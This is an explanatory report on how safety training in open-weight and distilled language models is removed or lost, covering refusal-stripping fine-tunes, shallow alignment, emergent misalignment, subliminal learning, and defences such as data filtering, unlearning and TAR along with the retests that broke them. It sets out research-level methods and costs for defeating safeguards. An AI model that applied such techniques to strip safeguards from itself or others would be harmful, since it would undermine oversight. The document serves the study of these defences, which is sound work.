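Researchers altered GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than $0.20, a figure people often quote as evidence against open weights. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) uses the result to argue that restricting open weights would not fix the underlying weakness, because many closed models can be fine-tuned too. That's true, but a company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the training examples, test the finished model and close the customer's account. These checks can fail, as they did in 2023, but the company can improve them. Toh and Jain note that nobody can do any of this for a downloaded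 copy.

About a month after that paper, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported removing the refusals from the largest Llama 2 chatbot, which has 70 billion parameters. They spent less than $200 and used a single graphics chip. The altered model refused about 1% of the requests in two sets of harmful prompts, and it did about as well as the original on two tests of general ability.

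GLM-5.3 is more than ten times larger, and Fasano and colleagues removed its refusals despite Zhipu's two extra weeks of safety work. According to Vonk, the altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90% for the original, and its score on science questions didn't drop. The 100% compliance in the table above comes from the simulated attack, so it doesn't mean the altered model agreed to everything.

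Anthropic spent about $4,400 on the work, for 2,200 hours of chip time. The cost is often reported as about $1,200, which is Anthropic's estimate for a team that had done it before and needed only about 600 hours. Both figures work out at $2 an hour, and neither seems to include wages.

These costs have hardly changed since 2023 relative to the size of the model. Lermen and colleagues spent at most $2.90 per billion parameters. Anthropic spent $5.80, and its practised team would spend $1.60. The methods differed, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that three more years of work on safety training have made refusals expensive to remove. Anthropic's $4,400 is about a thousandth of what it cost to pretrain gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller model. Some developers have tried to build safeguards that resist removal, but most released models don't have them.

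Few users need to spend even $1,200, because altered copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

### Why safety training is easily lost

The leading explanation is that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) argues for this.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. Researchers can therefore compare a chatbot with its base model step by step, by giving both the same text so far and seeing how much their probabilities differ. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

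D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

P(x) is the probability the chatbot gives to token x, Q(x) is the probability the base model gives to it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The divergence is zero if the two models give every token the same probability. It grows large when the chatbot gives high probabilities to tokens that have low probabilities under the base model.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Someone has just made a harmful request, and for simplicity the first word can only begin a refusal ("Sorry") or an answer ("Sure"). The chatbot gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, and the base model gives it 0.1. The divergence is

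0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76

Now suppose that both models are 20 words into a harmful answer. The next word is again one of two. The chatbot puts the chances at 0.6 and 0.4, and the base model puts them at 0.5 each. The divergence is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.02

The chatbot and its base model differ almost 90 times as much at the first word of a harmful answer as at the twenty-first. By then, the chatbot continues the answer much as the base model would.

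Qi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Using harmful answers to their 330 requests, they measured how much the chatbot's predictions differed from the base model's at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small after that. The chatbots' refusals were also uniform. When Llama 2 answered these requests itself, 96% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

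The researchers also tested the idea in reverse, by making a base model behave safely. The Llama 2 base model, which has had no safety fine-tuning, gave harmful answers to about 69% of the requests. When the researchers started its reply with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16%, and starting with a slightly longer apology lowered it to about 2%. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training mostly had to make it start one.

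This helps explain the accidental losses. In nearly all the examples in an ordinary fine-tuning set, the model starts answering straight away, so training makes openings like "Sure" and "Here is" more likely, even for unrelated requests. Changing the first few tokens is enough to lose the refusal, because little of the safety training applies to later tokens.

Some of the 2026 results also fit this account. Kadadekar found that the compressed models that lost the most refusals had also stopped opening their refusals in a standard way (correlation 0.78). GLM-5.3, a far larger model that reasons before it answers, complied 92% of the time when Anthropic's researchers wrote the start of its reasoning.

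But Qi and colleagues studied models with about seven billion parameters, and developers have since had two years to train against this weakness. Refusal also depends on more than the first few tokens. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that it depends on a small part of the model's internal activity, so a change to the weights that affects little else can disable it.

### Refusals, abilities and new skills

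Headlines about "jailbroken" or "uncensored" models tend to treat three separate results as one: the model has stopped refusing, it is still as capable as before, and it has learned to do something harmful that it couldn't do before.

The loss of refusals is the easiest effect to demonstrate, because researchers only have to count refusals, but it doesn't show that the model's answers are any good. CAISI's biology test doesn't check accuracy, so a model that confidently described a procedure that couldn't work would score as badly as a model that described one that would work.

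Researchers can only tell whether an ability survived by testing the altered model on that ability. Lermen and colleagues and Anthropic both tested general knowledge or reasoning and found little or no loss. Those results are reassuring for someone who wants to use the altered model, but answering science questions is different from working through a long attack on a computer network. The effects of accidental changes are less predictable. Two of Kadadekar's compressed versions, both of a small Qwen model, lost their quality along with their refusals, which left them of little use to anyone.

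Removing refusals shouldn't give a model new skills. GLM-5.3 could already build browser exploits when Zhipu released it, and the $4,400 spent on removing its refusals only made it do so on request. Adding a skill takes more work, because the model needs further training. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained it to be as capable as they could make it at biology and hacking, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released four months before gpt-oss. OpenAI has far more expertise and computing power than most people who might attempt this, so the result was a reasonable argument for releasing gpt-oss, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger open models of 2026.

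A model can also become harmful while its refusals stay mostly intact. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice about unrelated subjects. In the best-known version, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave disturbing answers to about 20% of a set of innocent questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. Yet the fine-tuned model still refused most openly harmful requests, far more than a version trained to comply. A test that only counted refusals would therefore have missed most of the change.

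## Whether a distilled model inherits its teacher's safety training

A company that distils Claude gets none of Claude's weights. If the company's model refuses harmful requests, that behaviour came from training on Claude's answers, from the model the company started with, or from safety training the company added.

When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude in February 2026, it said that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", but two sentences later it said only that they were "unlikely to retain" them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic co-founded, published its *Issue Brief* (2026) on the same day. The brief is also inconsistent about this, saying first that copiers take a model's abilities "without necessarily replicating" its safety measures and later that distilled models learn "little, if any" of the safety training.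 Neither document reports an experiment.

Part of the claim is true by definition, because a distilled model learns from Claude's answers, and those don't contain Anthropic's service-level safeguards, such as filters. At most, a copier might collect the message that users see when a filter blocks an answer. Whether a distilled model inherits the behaviour that Anthropic trained into Claude's weights, mainly refusals, is an open question.

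### How many refusals a copier collects

The copier chooses the prompts, and a company that wants a better programming model mostly sends programming tasks. DeepSeek was the one exception in the campaigns that Anthropic described, because it also asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to steer away from such topics, so it may have been collecting a kind of safeguard, though one that suited Chinese censors.

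Suppose a copier sends 100,000 prompts, of which 0.1% happen to be harmful, to a teacher that refuses 95% of harmful prompts:

- harmful prompts: 100,000 × 0.001 = 100
- refusals: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- harmful answers: 100 − 95 = 5

Suppose a copier collects 100,000 examples from a teacher model, 100 of them with harmful prompts, and the teacher refuses 95 of those. About one example in 1,050 is then a refusal. Copiers usually filter what they collect, and a filter that keeps only useful answers, such as code that runs, will also remove refusals, even if the copier didn't intend that. If it removes all 95, the student trains on 99,905 examples with no refusals and possibly all five harmful answers. Every harmful prompt left in the student's data then has an answer, even though the teacher refused 95% of the harmful prompts it received. A filter that misses one refusal in ten would leave nine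 or ten refusals in the data.

Even 95 refusals may be too few. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made LLaMA models substantially safer. Refusals are only about 0.1% of the data in the example above, though it isn't clear whether the share or the absolute number matters more. Real campaigns can also be much bigger. At the same rates, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would include 12,350 refusals, which might be enough if the company kept them.

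### The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

The most studied student models are the six that DeepSeek distilled from R1. R1 had a round of safety training, but DeepSeek documents none for the students, as Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025).

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared the largest student with R1 and with Llama 3.3 70B, the safety-trained chatbot it was fine-tuned from. The table gives each model's share of unsafe responses.

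| Test | R1 (teacher) | Llama 3.3 (starting model) | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 48.4% | 47.1% | 54.0% |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 92.6% | 72.9% | 77.7% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 50.4% | 29.6% | 56.8% |
| Phishing conversations | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |

The student was less safe than its starting model on all four tests, though the difference on cyberattacks is small enough to be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on R1's answers damaged Meta's safety training, as fine-tuning on harmless data often does. But R1 was also less safe than Llama 3.3 on every test, so the student may instead have learned its less safe behavior from R1. These figures don't show which explanation is right.

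The same student did better in Chinese. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested all six students for the telecoms company China Unicom. The largest one refused 55% of risky questions, against 52% for Llama 3.3, and gave harmful answers half as often (3.5% against 6.9%). The extra refusals all came from questions about "violation of values", where the refusal rate rose from 72% to 81%, but the rate on discriminatory questions fell from 26% to 20%. R1 avoids topics that the Chinese government censors, and the student may have learned some of this avoidance from R1's answers.

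China Unicom's other five comparisons don't measure how distillation changed the students, because they use the wrong "before" models. The researchers used the official chat versions of Qwen and Llama, which have had safety fine-tuning, but DeepSeek started those five students from versions without it. Even so, the students refused 59% to 63% of the risky questions, about as often as the official chat versions, which refused 59% to 64%. The students most likely learned to refuse from R1's answers, although base models also pick up some refusals from the web, which is full of chatbots' replies.

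Yamaguchi and colleagues found another sign of inheritance. In the student built on Llama 8B, some opening sentences in the model's reasoning nearly always led to a refusal, while others that meant almost the same thing led to compliance. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in a student built on Qwen. The two students share a teacher but not a starting model, so they probably learned the pattern from R1. (The published examples cover only a few prompts.)

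If R1's students did inherit its refusals, they did so only partly. The Llama 8B student complied with 44% of the harmful requests in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026). Results for other behaviour are also mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from reasoning teachers with ordinary chat models. The distilled models agreed with stereotypes about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%) but leaked less private information.

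### Students that start out safe

To find out whether distillation itself weakens safety training, researchers need a teacher that is safer than R1. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) distilled safety-trained teachers from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families into smaller safety-trained models, using harmless instructions. After distillation, the Llama student's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 12% to 40%. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, the Gemma student's rate rose from 16% to 51%.

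Budathoki and colleagues also fine-tuned the same students on the same instructions without a teacher. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose to 53%, and Qwen's on HarmBench reached 32%, against 31% with a teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore explains nearly all of the damage to those two, but the Llama student's rate was 23% without a teacher and 40% with one. The format of the training examples also had a large effect. The distilled Gemma student reached only 19% when the examples were in plain text instead of the usual chat format.

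In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) spent about $12 training Llama 3 8B on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model. On 50 harmful medical prompts, the teacher refused 86% of the time, the starting model 22% and the student 6%. These rates suggest that refusals don't transfer, but a classifier in the same study rated 66% of the teacher's answers unsafe. At least half of the teacher's answers therefore counted as both refusals and unsafe, so one of the two measures is unreliable. The student did worst on both measures, and again on a larger set of 5,000 prompts, so it is probably less safe than the other two models, though the exact percentages may be wrong.

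### Showing the student refusals

All of those students learned from data with few or no harmful prompts. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead tried to teach refusals directly. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini, trained three small chat models on its replies, and tested them on a different set of harmful prompts.

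| Model | Unsafe answers before | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | | |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on the full set of replies made none of the students safer, and it made Gemma much less safe. Llama's change could be due to chance. About 57% of the replies were short, plain refusals, and a third were careful, partly helpful answers on sensitive subjects. When Max Zhang and colleagues removed the careful answers, two of the three students ended up safer than they had started, but all three still lost some ability at school mathematics.

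This fits the theory that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. A student model trained on plain refusals learns to open with an apology. Careful answers open like any other answer, so a small model trained on them may learn to start discussing the subject without learning where o1-mini would have stopped. Max Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

Distillation can preserve more of a teacher's safety when developers set out to transfer it. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the students learned its safe behaviour without the excessive refusals. Some loss is still common. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), students trained to imitate a teacher's reasoning about safety rules remained less safe than their teachers, and some of their unsafe answers traced back to behaviour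 the starting model already had. *DART* (2026) reports a student that gained its teacher's reasoning ability without the teacher's restraint, and suggests that distillation passes on explicit knowledge more readily than unstated limits.

A developer who copies a model can also add safety training afterwards. China Unicom fine-tuned R1 and its six students on about 50,000 examples of safety instructions and worked reasoning. Refusals of risky questions rose by about 18 percentage points, with no significant loss of reasoning ability. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to make the students, so adding safety training takes little work by comparison, and a distilled model without refusals mostly reflects its maker's choice.

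### Subliminal learning

So far the argument has assumed that a student can learn only what the teacher's answers show. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues found an exception. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the experiment, which goes like this:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
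3. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The effect appears mainly when the student and the teacher began with the same weights, or closely matching ones. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and some training then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The student now learns to match the teacher's outputs on any prompts at all. Write J for a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The gap between the two models' outputs is then about JΔ, and one small training step of size η moves the student's weights by

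step = η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own shift is

Δ · step = η |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts were about. The argument fails if the two models started from different weights, because weights in the same position then have different functions in each model. The argument also covers only one small step and doesn't predict how large the effect will be.

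In practice the effect is easily lost. Nief and colleagues saw it when they fine-tuned a small add-on to the weights, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also depended on context. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training data, and in 13% when the test had no such instruction.

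Weakened refusals can spread in this way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened a teacher's refusals by varying amounts, collected its answers to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained fresh copies of the original model on them. The most weakened Qwen teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of harmful prompts, up from 4%. Its student gave them to 60%, while a student of the unweakened teacher gave them to 6%. The share of the damage that passed to the student is therefore

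(60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61

For Llama 2, the share was at most about a third, and it stayed close to zero until the teacher was badly weakened. König and colleagues didn't test whether a safe teacher's harmless answers make an unsafe student safer.

### What this means for copying between companies

DeepSeek and Moonshot train their own base models, so their students don't share Claude's starting weights. The mathematical argument therefore gives no reason to expect those students to pick up Claude's refusals from training on its answers about code.

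A student may not inherit its teacher's refusals even if it starts from the same weights. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, such as a nonsense word. The teachers refused at least 99% of these requests, but students trained on their written answers refused at most 3%, even when student and teacher had started as the same model. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token on ordinary prompts refused between 19% and 86%, but someone copying Claude sees only the text. The parallel with real refusals is imperfect, because a harmful request is much easier to recognise than an arbitrary trigger, and the largest of these models had only about four billion parameters. But in both cases, the teacher's answers to harmless prompts contain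 little sign of the refusals.

General attitudes to harm seem to transfer more easily than refusals. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of a Qwen teacher to accept risks to people for the sake of a task, and another to avoid them. Both then answered the same science and reasoning questions, none of which involved harm. Students from other model families, trained on these answers, moved toward their own teacher's attitude to harm. When a business goal conflicted with someone's safety, a student built on IBM's Granite chose the safer option 52% of the time if it had learned from the cautious teacher and 28% if from the other. Later preference training made the students more cautious but didn't close the gap.

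On standard refusal tests, though, Tang and Yen found no consistent difference between the two teachers' students. The effect was also weaker with a pair of Mistral teachers, and it hardly showed up when those teachers had Granite as their student. If a company trained a model on Claude's answers about code, the model might therefore pick up some of Claude's caution without its refusals. That would be a partial and possibly useful exception to Anthropic's claim. But Tang and Yen trained their teachers to differ sharply, and ordinary models may have much less to pass on.

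Anthropic's weaker statement is fairly well supported. The service-level safeguards are certainly lost, and the experiments give good reason to think that refusals mostly don't transfer unless the copier collects and keeps them. This is still an inference about the Chinese companies, since nearly all the experiments used small models and none used Claude as the teacher.

The claim that distilled models lack safeguards is too broad. US agencies accuse Zhipu of distilling Claude, yet its GLM-5.3 refused most clearly harmful requests before anyone altered it. Those refusals were easy to overcome, so Anthropic could fairly say the model lacked the "necessary" safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether the refusals came from Zhipu's own safety training or partly from Claude's answers.

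The missing comparison is again between two versions of a base model, one trained with Claude's answers and one without. This time both would be tested on harmful requests, before any other safety training. The test would also include the original base model and Claude. Anthropic could run this comparison without help from the companies it accuses, because it has Claude's answers and DeepSeek has published the weights of a large base model.

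## Safeguards designed to withstand modification

Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400, and the model's weights still contained the knowledge it had been trained to withhold. Researchers who want safeguards to last after release have therefore focused on the knowledge itself. The most effective method so far has been to leave it out of training. Researchers have also tried erasing it afterwards and training the model so that the knowledge is hard to restore.

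### Measuring resistance as a cost

Enough further training will undo any safeguard in the weights, as Casper and colleagues point out, so a developer can only hope to make the job expensive. Tamper resistance is that expense, the least anyone would have to spend to restore a blocked ability to a stated level:

cost(t) = min (D + n × c)

Here t is the score that counts as restored, D is the price of the training examples, n is the number of training steps and c is the price of one step. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model has processed a small batch of text. The minimum is over all attacks that raise the score to t.

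Suppose a model scored 70% on a four-choice test before its developer blocked the subject and 25% afterwards, the score expected from guessing. A few training steps may bring the score back to 35%, but reaching 65% may take many more. A claim that a safeguard "withstood 500 steps" therefore means little without the model's score after those steps.

A safeguard's strength is the least effort needed to remove it, so one successful attack sets a permanent upper limit on that strength. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, since a better one may exist. Only the first person to remove the safeguard has to make the effort, because everyone else can download the altered weights.

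### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about biological threats. They measured the models' "proxy" knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public multiple-choice test. Proxy knowledge is expert biology that is fairly harmless in itself but related to what a weapon maker would need.

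Their filter has two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on biothreat subjects, and a program searched all the training data for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed at this stage.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and rejected those it rated as too close to the subject.

Filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost less than $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The classifier used 0.83% of the computing needed to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues also made a stricter version that skipped the classifier and threw out every flagged document. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless.

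The models have 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, so they are small and weak by current standards. The WMDP biology test also needed correcting, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related papers, in up to 10,000 steps, and found substantial resistance throughout. The best earlier safeguards had failed after a few hundred steps at most. One of those, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activity. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking but made no difference to the filtered models.

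Filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' scores for common sense, reading or knowledge outside biology. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much a stricter filter would reduce a model's usefulness to biologists.

The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $68 at $2 per chip-hour. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates the cost at about $200. The attack used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the models' original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much, because someone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more.

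On a model with GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters, the same attack would cost roughly $22,000 if the price per step rose in proportion to the model's size. This is a crude guess, because the number of steps needed might also change with size, and the forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of this.

O'Brien and colleagues put more weight on D, the cost of the data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and text that was actually dangerous might be much harder to put together. I find this more convincing than the step count, but once someone has paid for a dataset, they can share it with others.

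The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biothreat papers to include errors, then mixed the altered papers into the last stage of training. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the fake papers still familiarised the models with biology, which helped them guess.

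Filtering training data seems to work for removing knowledge but not for preventing unwanted behaviour. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it, and leaving out examples of harmful behaviour hasn't reliably made models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no specific knowledge to be rude or compliant.

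### Unlearning

A developer whose model has already learned something dangerous can try to remove it, which researchers call unlearning. One simple method trains the model to minimise

L = −L_forget + L_retain

L_forget is the model's prediction error on text about the unwanted subject, and L_retain is its error on text it should still handle well. Because of the minus sign, training raises the first error while keeping the second low. Another method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity towards a random direction when it processes text about the unwanted subject.

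Both can bring a model's score on the unwanted subject close to guessing, but a little further training can restore it. Bengio and colleagues cite research that reversed such techniques with fewer than 100 training examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) cites a case in which ten examples unrelated to the unwanted subject were enough. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model a field of science, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

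Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested how far this problem goes. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, which they called the oracle, on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's predictions on text in both languages, until the two models' predictions hardly differed. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean about as thoroughly as a model can.

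But when they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. They got the same result with arithmetic, using models that were supposed to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Two models can therefore give nearly identical answers and still differ greatly in how much training it takes to restore an ability.

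Lee and colleagues also trained a third model to match the oracle, starting from random weights. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. This suggested a remedy of unlearning first and then distilling the unlearned model into a new one. A student tends not to pick up its teacher's refusals, and it similarly does not pick up knowledge that the teacher has but no longer displays. In their experiments, students of unlearned models were much harder to retrain than the unlearned models themselves.

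Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so the researchers looked for a compromise. They damaged the unlearned model's weights and then repaired them by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × noise

Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 erases the old model completely. In between, raising α makes the unwanted ability harder to restore but the repair slower. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computing.

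The method still costs most of what a new model would. If the same 60% to 80% share applied to gpt-oss-120b, which cost about $4 million to pretrain, the developer would have to spend another $2.4 million to $3.2 million. The method makes more sense for a company that already planned to distil its model.

Those results come from toy models. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, Lee and colleagues used a milder version that shrank every weight by a quarter. The model relearned the WMDP material on biology and hacking more slowly, but it scored about 4.9% lower on a general knowledge test. Other methods achieved a similar balance between slower relearning and general knowledge. The researchers attribute these results to too little repair, since they used only 0.015% as much data as Google had used to train the original.

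### Training against simulated tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct approach called TAR. Ordinary unlearning makes a model perform badly on a subject, and TAR tries to make sure it still does after someone has attacked it.

The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats the following steps:

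1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much of the blocked ability the copy has regained.
3. Adjust the original model so that the next attacked copy will regain less.
4. In the same adjustment, keep the original's behaviour on other subjects close to what it was.

The attacker's training sits inside the developer's training, so the objective has two levels. The developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

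λ₁ × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

The inner level finds attack(θ), the weights after a simulated attack. The outer level adjusts θ, the weights that the developer will release. L_TR is low when the attacked model does badly on the dangerous subject. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much resistance counts relative to usefulness, and for biology the researchers used λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 1.

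The second term protects everything else:

L_retain(θ) = prediction error on ordinary text + ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖²

Here h is the model's internal activity as it processes that text, and θ₀ is the model before this training began. The squared difference penalises any change in that activity.

Calculating exactly how a change to the original model's weights would alter the result of a 64-step attack takes a great deal of computation. As a shortcut, Tamirisa and colleagues work out which adjustment would make the attacked copy worse, then apply that adjustment to the original.

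The choice of L_TR also mattered a lot. Maximising the attacked model's uncertainty, so that it spread its predictions evenly over the possible next tokens, worked better than maximising the attacker's prediction error. When the researchers maximised the error, the model learned to produce huge errors for the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered.

The researchers tested TAR on Meta's Llama 3 8B chatbot with up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table compares TAR with RMU on the WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25%.

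| Blocked subject | Safeguard | Score on other subjects | Blocked subject before attack | Blocked subject after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
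| Hacking | None | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Hacking | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Hacking | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

In biology, the attacks restored most of the knowledge that RMU had hidden but only a little of what TAR had. However, TAR also lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a loss few developers would accept in a product.

The last column also makes TAR look more robust than it would be against a real attacker, because it averages over all the attacks and an attacker needs only the one that works best. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that the model held up less well against some attacks that differed from the ones in its training.

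TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary chatbot.

### Independent tests

Four months after the TAR paper, Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which re-examined TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful text looks like noise. Small changes to the original tests were enough to overturn their conclusions. In some cases the researchers only had to repeat an attack with different random numbers. In others they changed the training software, the data or the prompt format. They caution against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state.

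*Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that introduced RepNoise, had reported some of this in an appendix. With one random seed the defence survived three passes through the attack data, and with another it failed in the first. The developers also found a stronger attack that defeated the defence, but left that attack out of the main results.

O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to train, and because two independent groups had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

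Developers often report that these defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In tests by other people, the best methods applied after pretraining last for several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues.

*A Few Steps Further*, a retest from May 2026, extended the work from two defences to six. Its main point is that the attacker decides how long to train, so a defence that survives 500 steps may still fail if the attacker continues. The paper borrows a rule from older research on attacks against AI, which is to double the length of the attack and check that it doesn't become more successful. There are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

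The same caution applies to filtering, because the 10,000-step result comes from the team that built the filter. Casper and O'Brien, who led that work, are also the first two names on the review that is favorable to filtering. Other groups have had success with filtering, but OpenAI's researchers found it ineffective when they tested a version on gpt-oss. Developers seldom publish how much they filtered or how, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's filter was too weak or the method works less well on large models.

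These safeguards still have no generally accepted benchmark. Casper and colleagues know of two recent toolkits for testing models under tampering, but neither covers every kind of change a user could make.

### Supplying what the filter removed

Someone may be able to get a filtered model's help without retraining it, by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the text, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either did alone. But no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

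A model trained without biology may add little for a person who already has the right paper, because that person can read it without a model. However, AI agents can now search for papers themselves. A model trained without biology might search poorly, just as novices are worse than experts at finding and judging technical material. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

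*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, broadens the objection. People who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity for much less than fine-tuning costs. A safeguard that makes fine-tuning expensive therefore adds little to cost(t) if one of these cheaper methods achieves the same score.

Evo 2 is a harder case because the data left out of its training is easy to find. The model was trained on DNA sequences rather than ordinary text, and its largest version has 40 billion parameters. The forum post credits it with designing a new bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, but scientists publish many of these genomes for legitimate research, and anyone with the weights could fine-tune the model on them.

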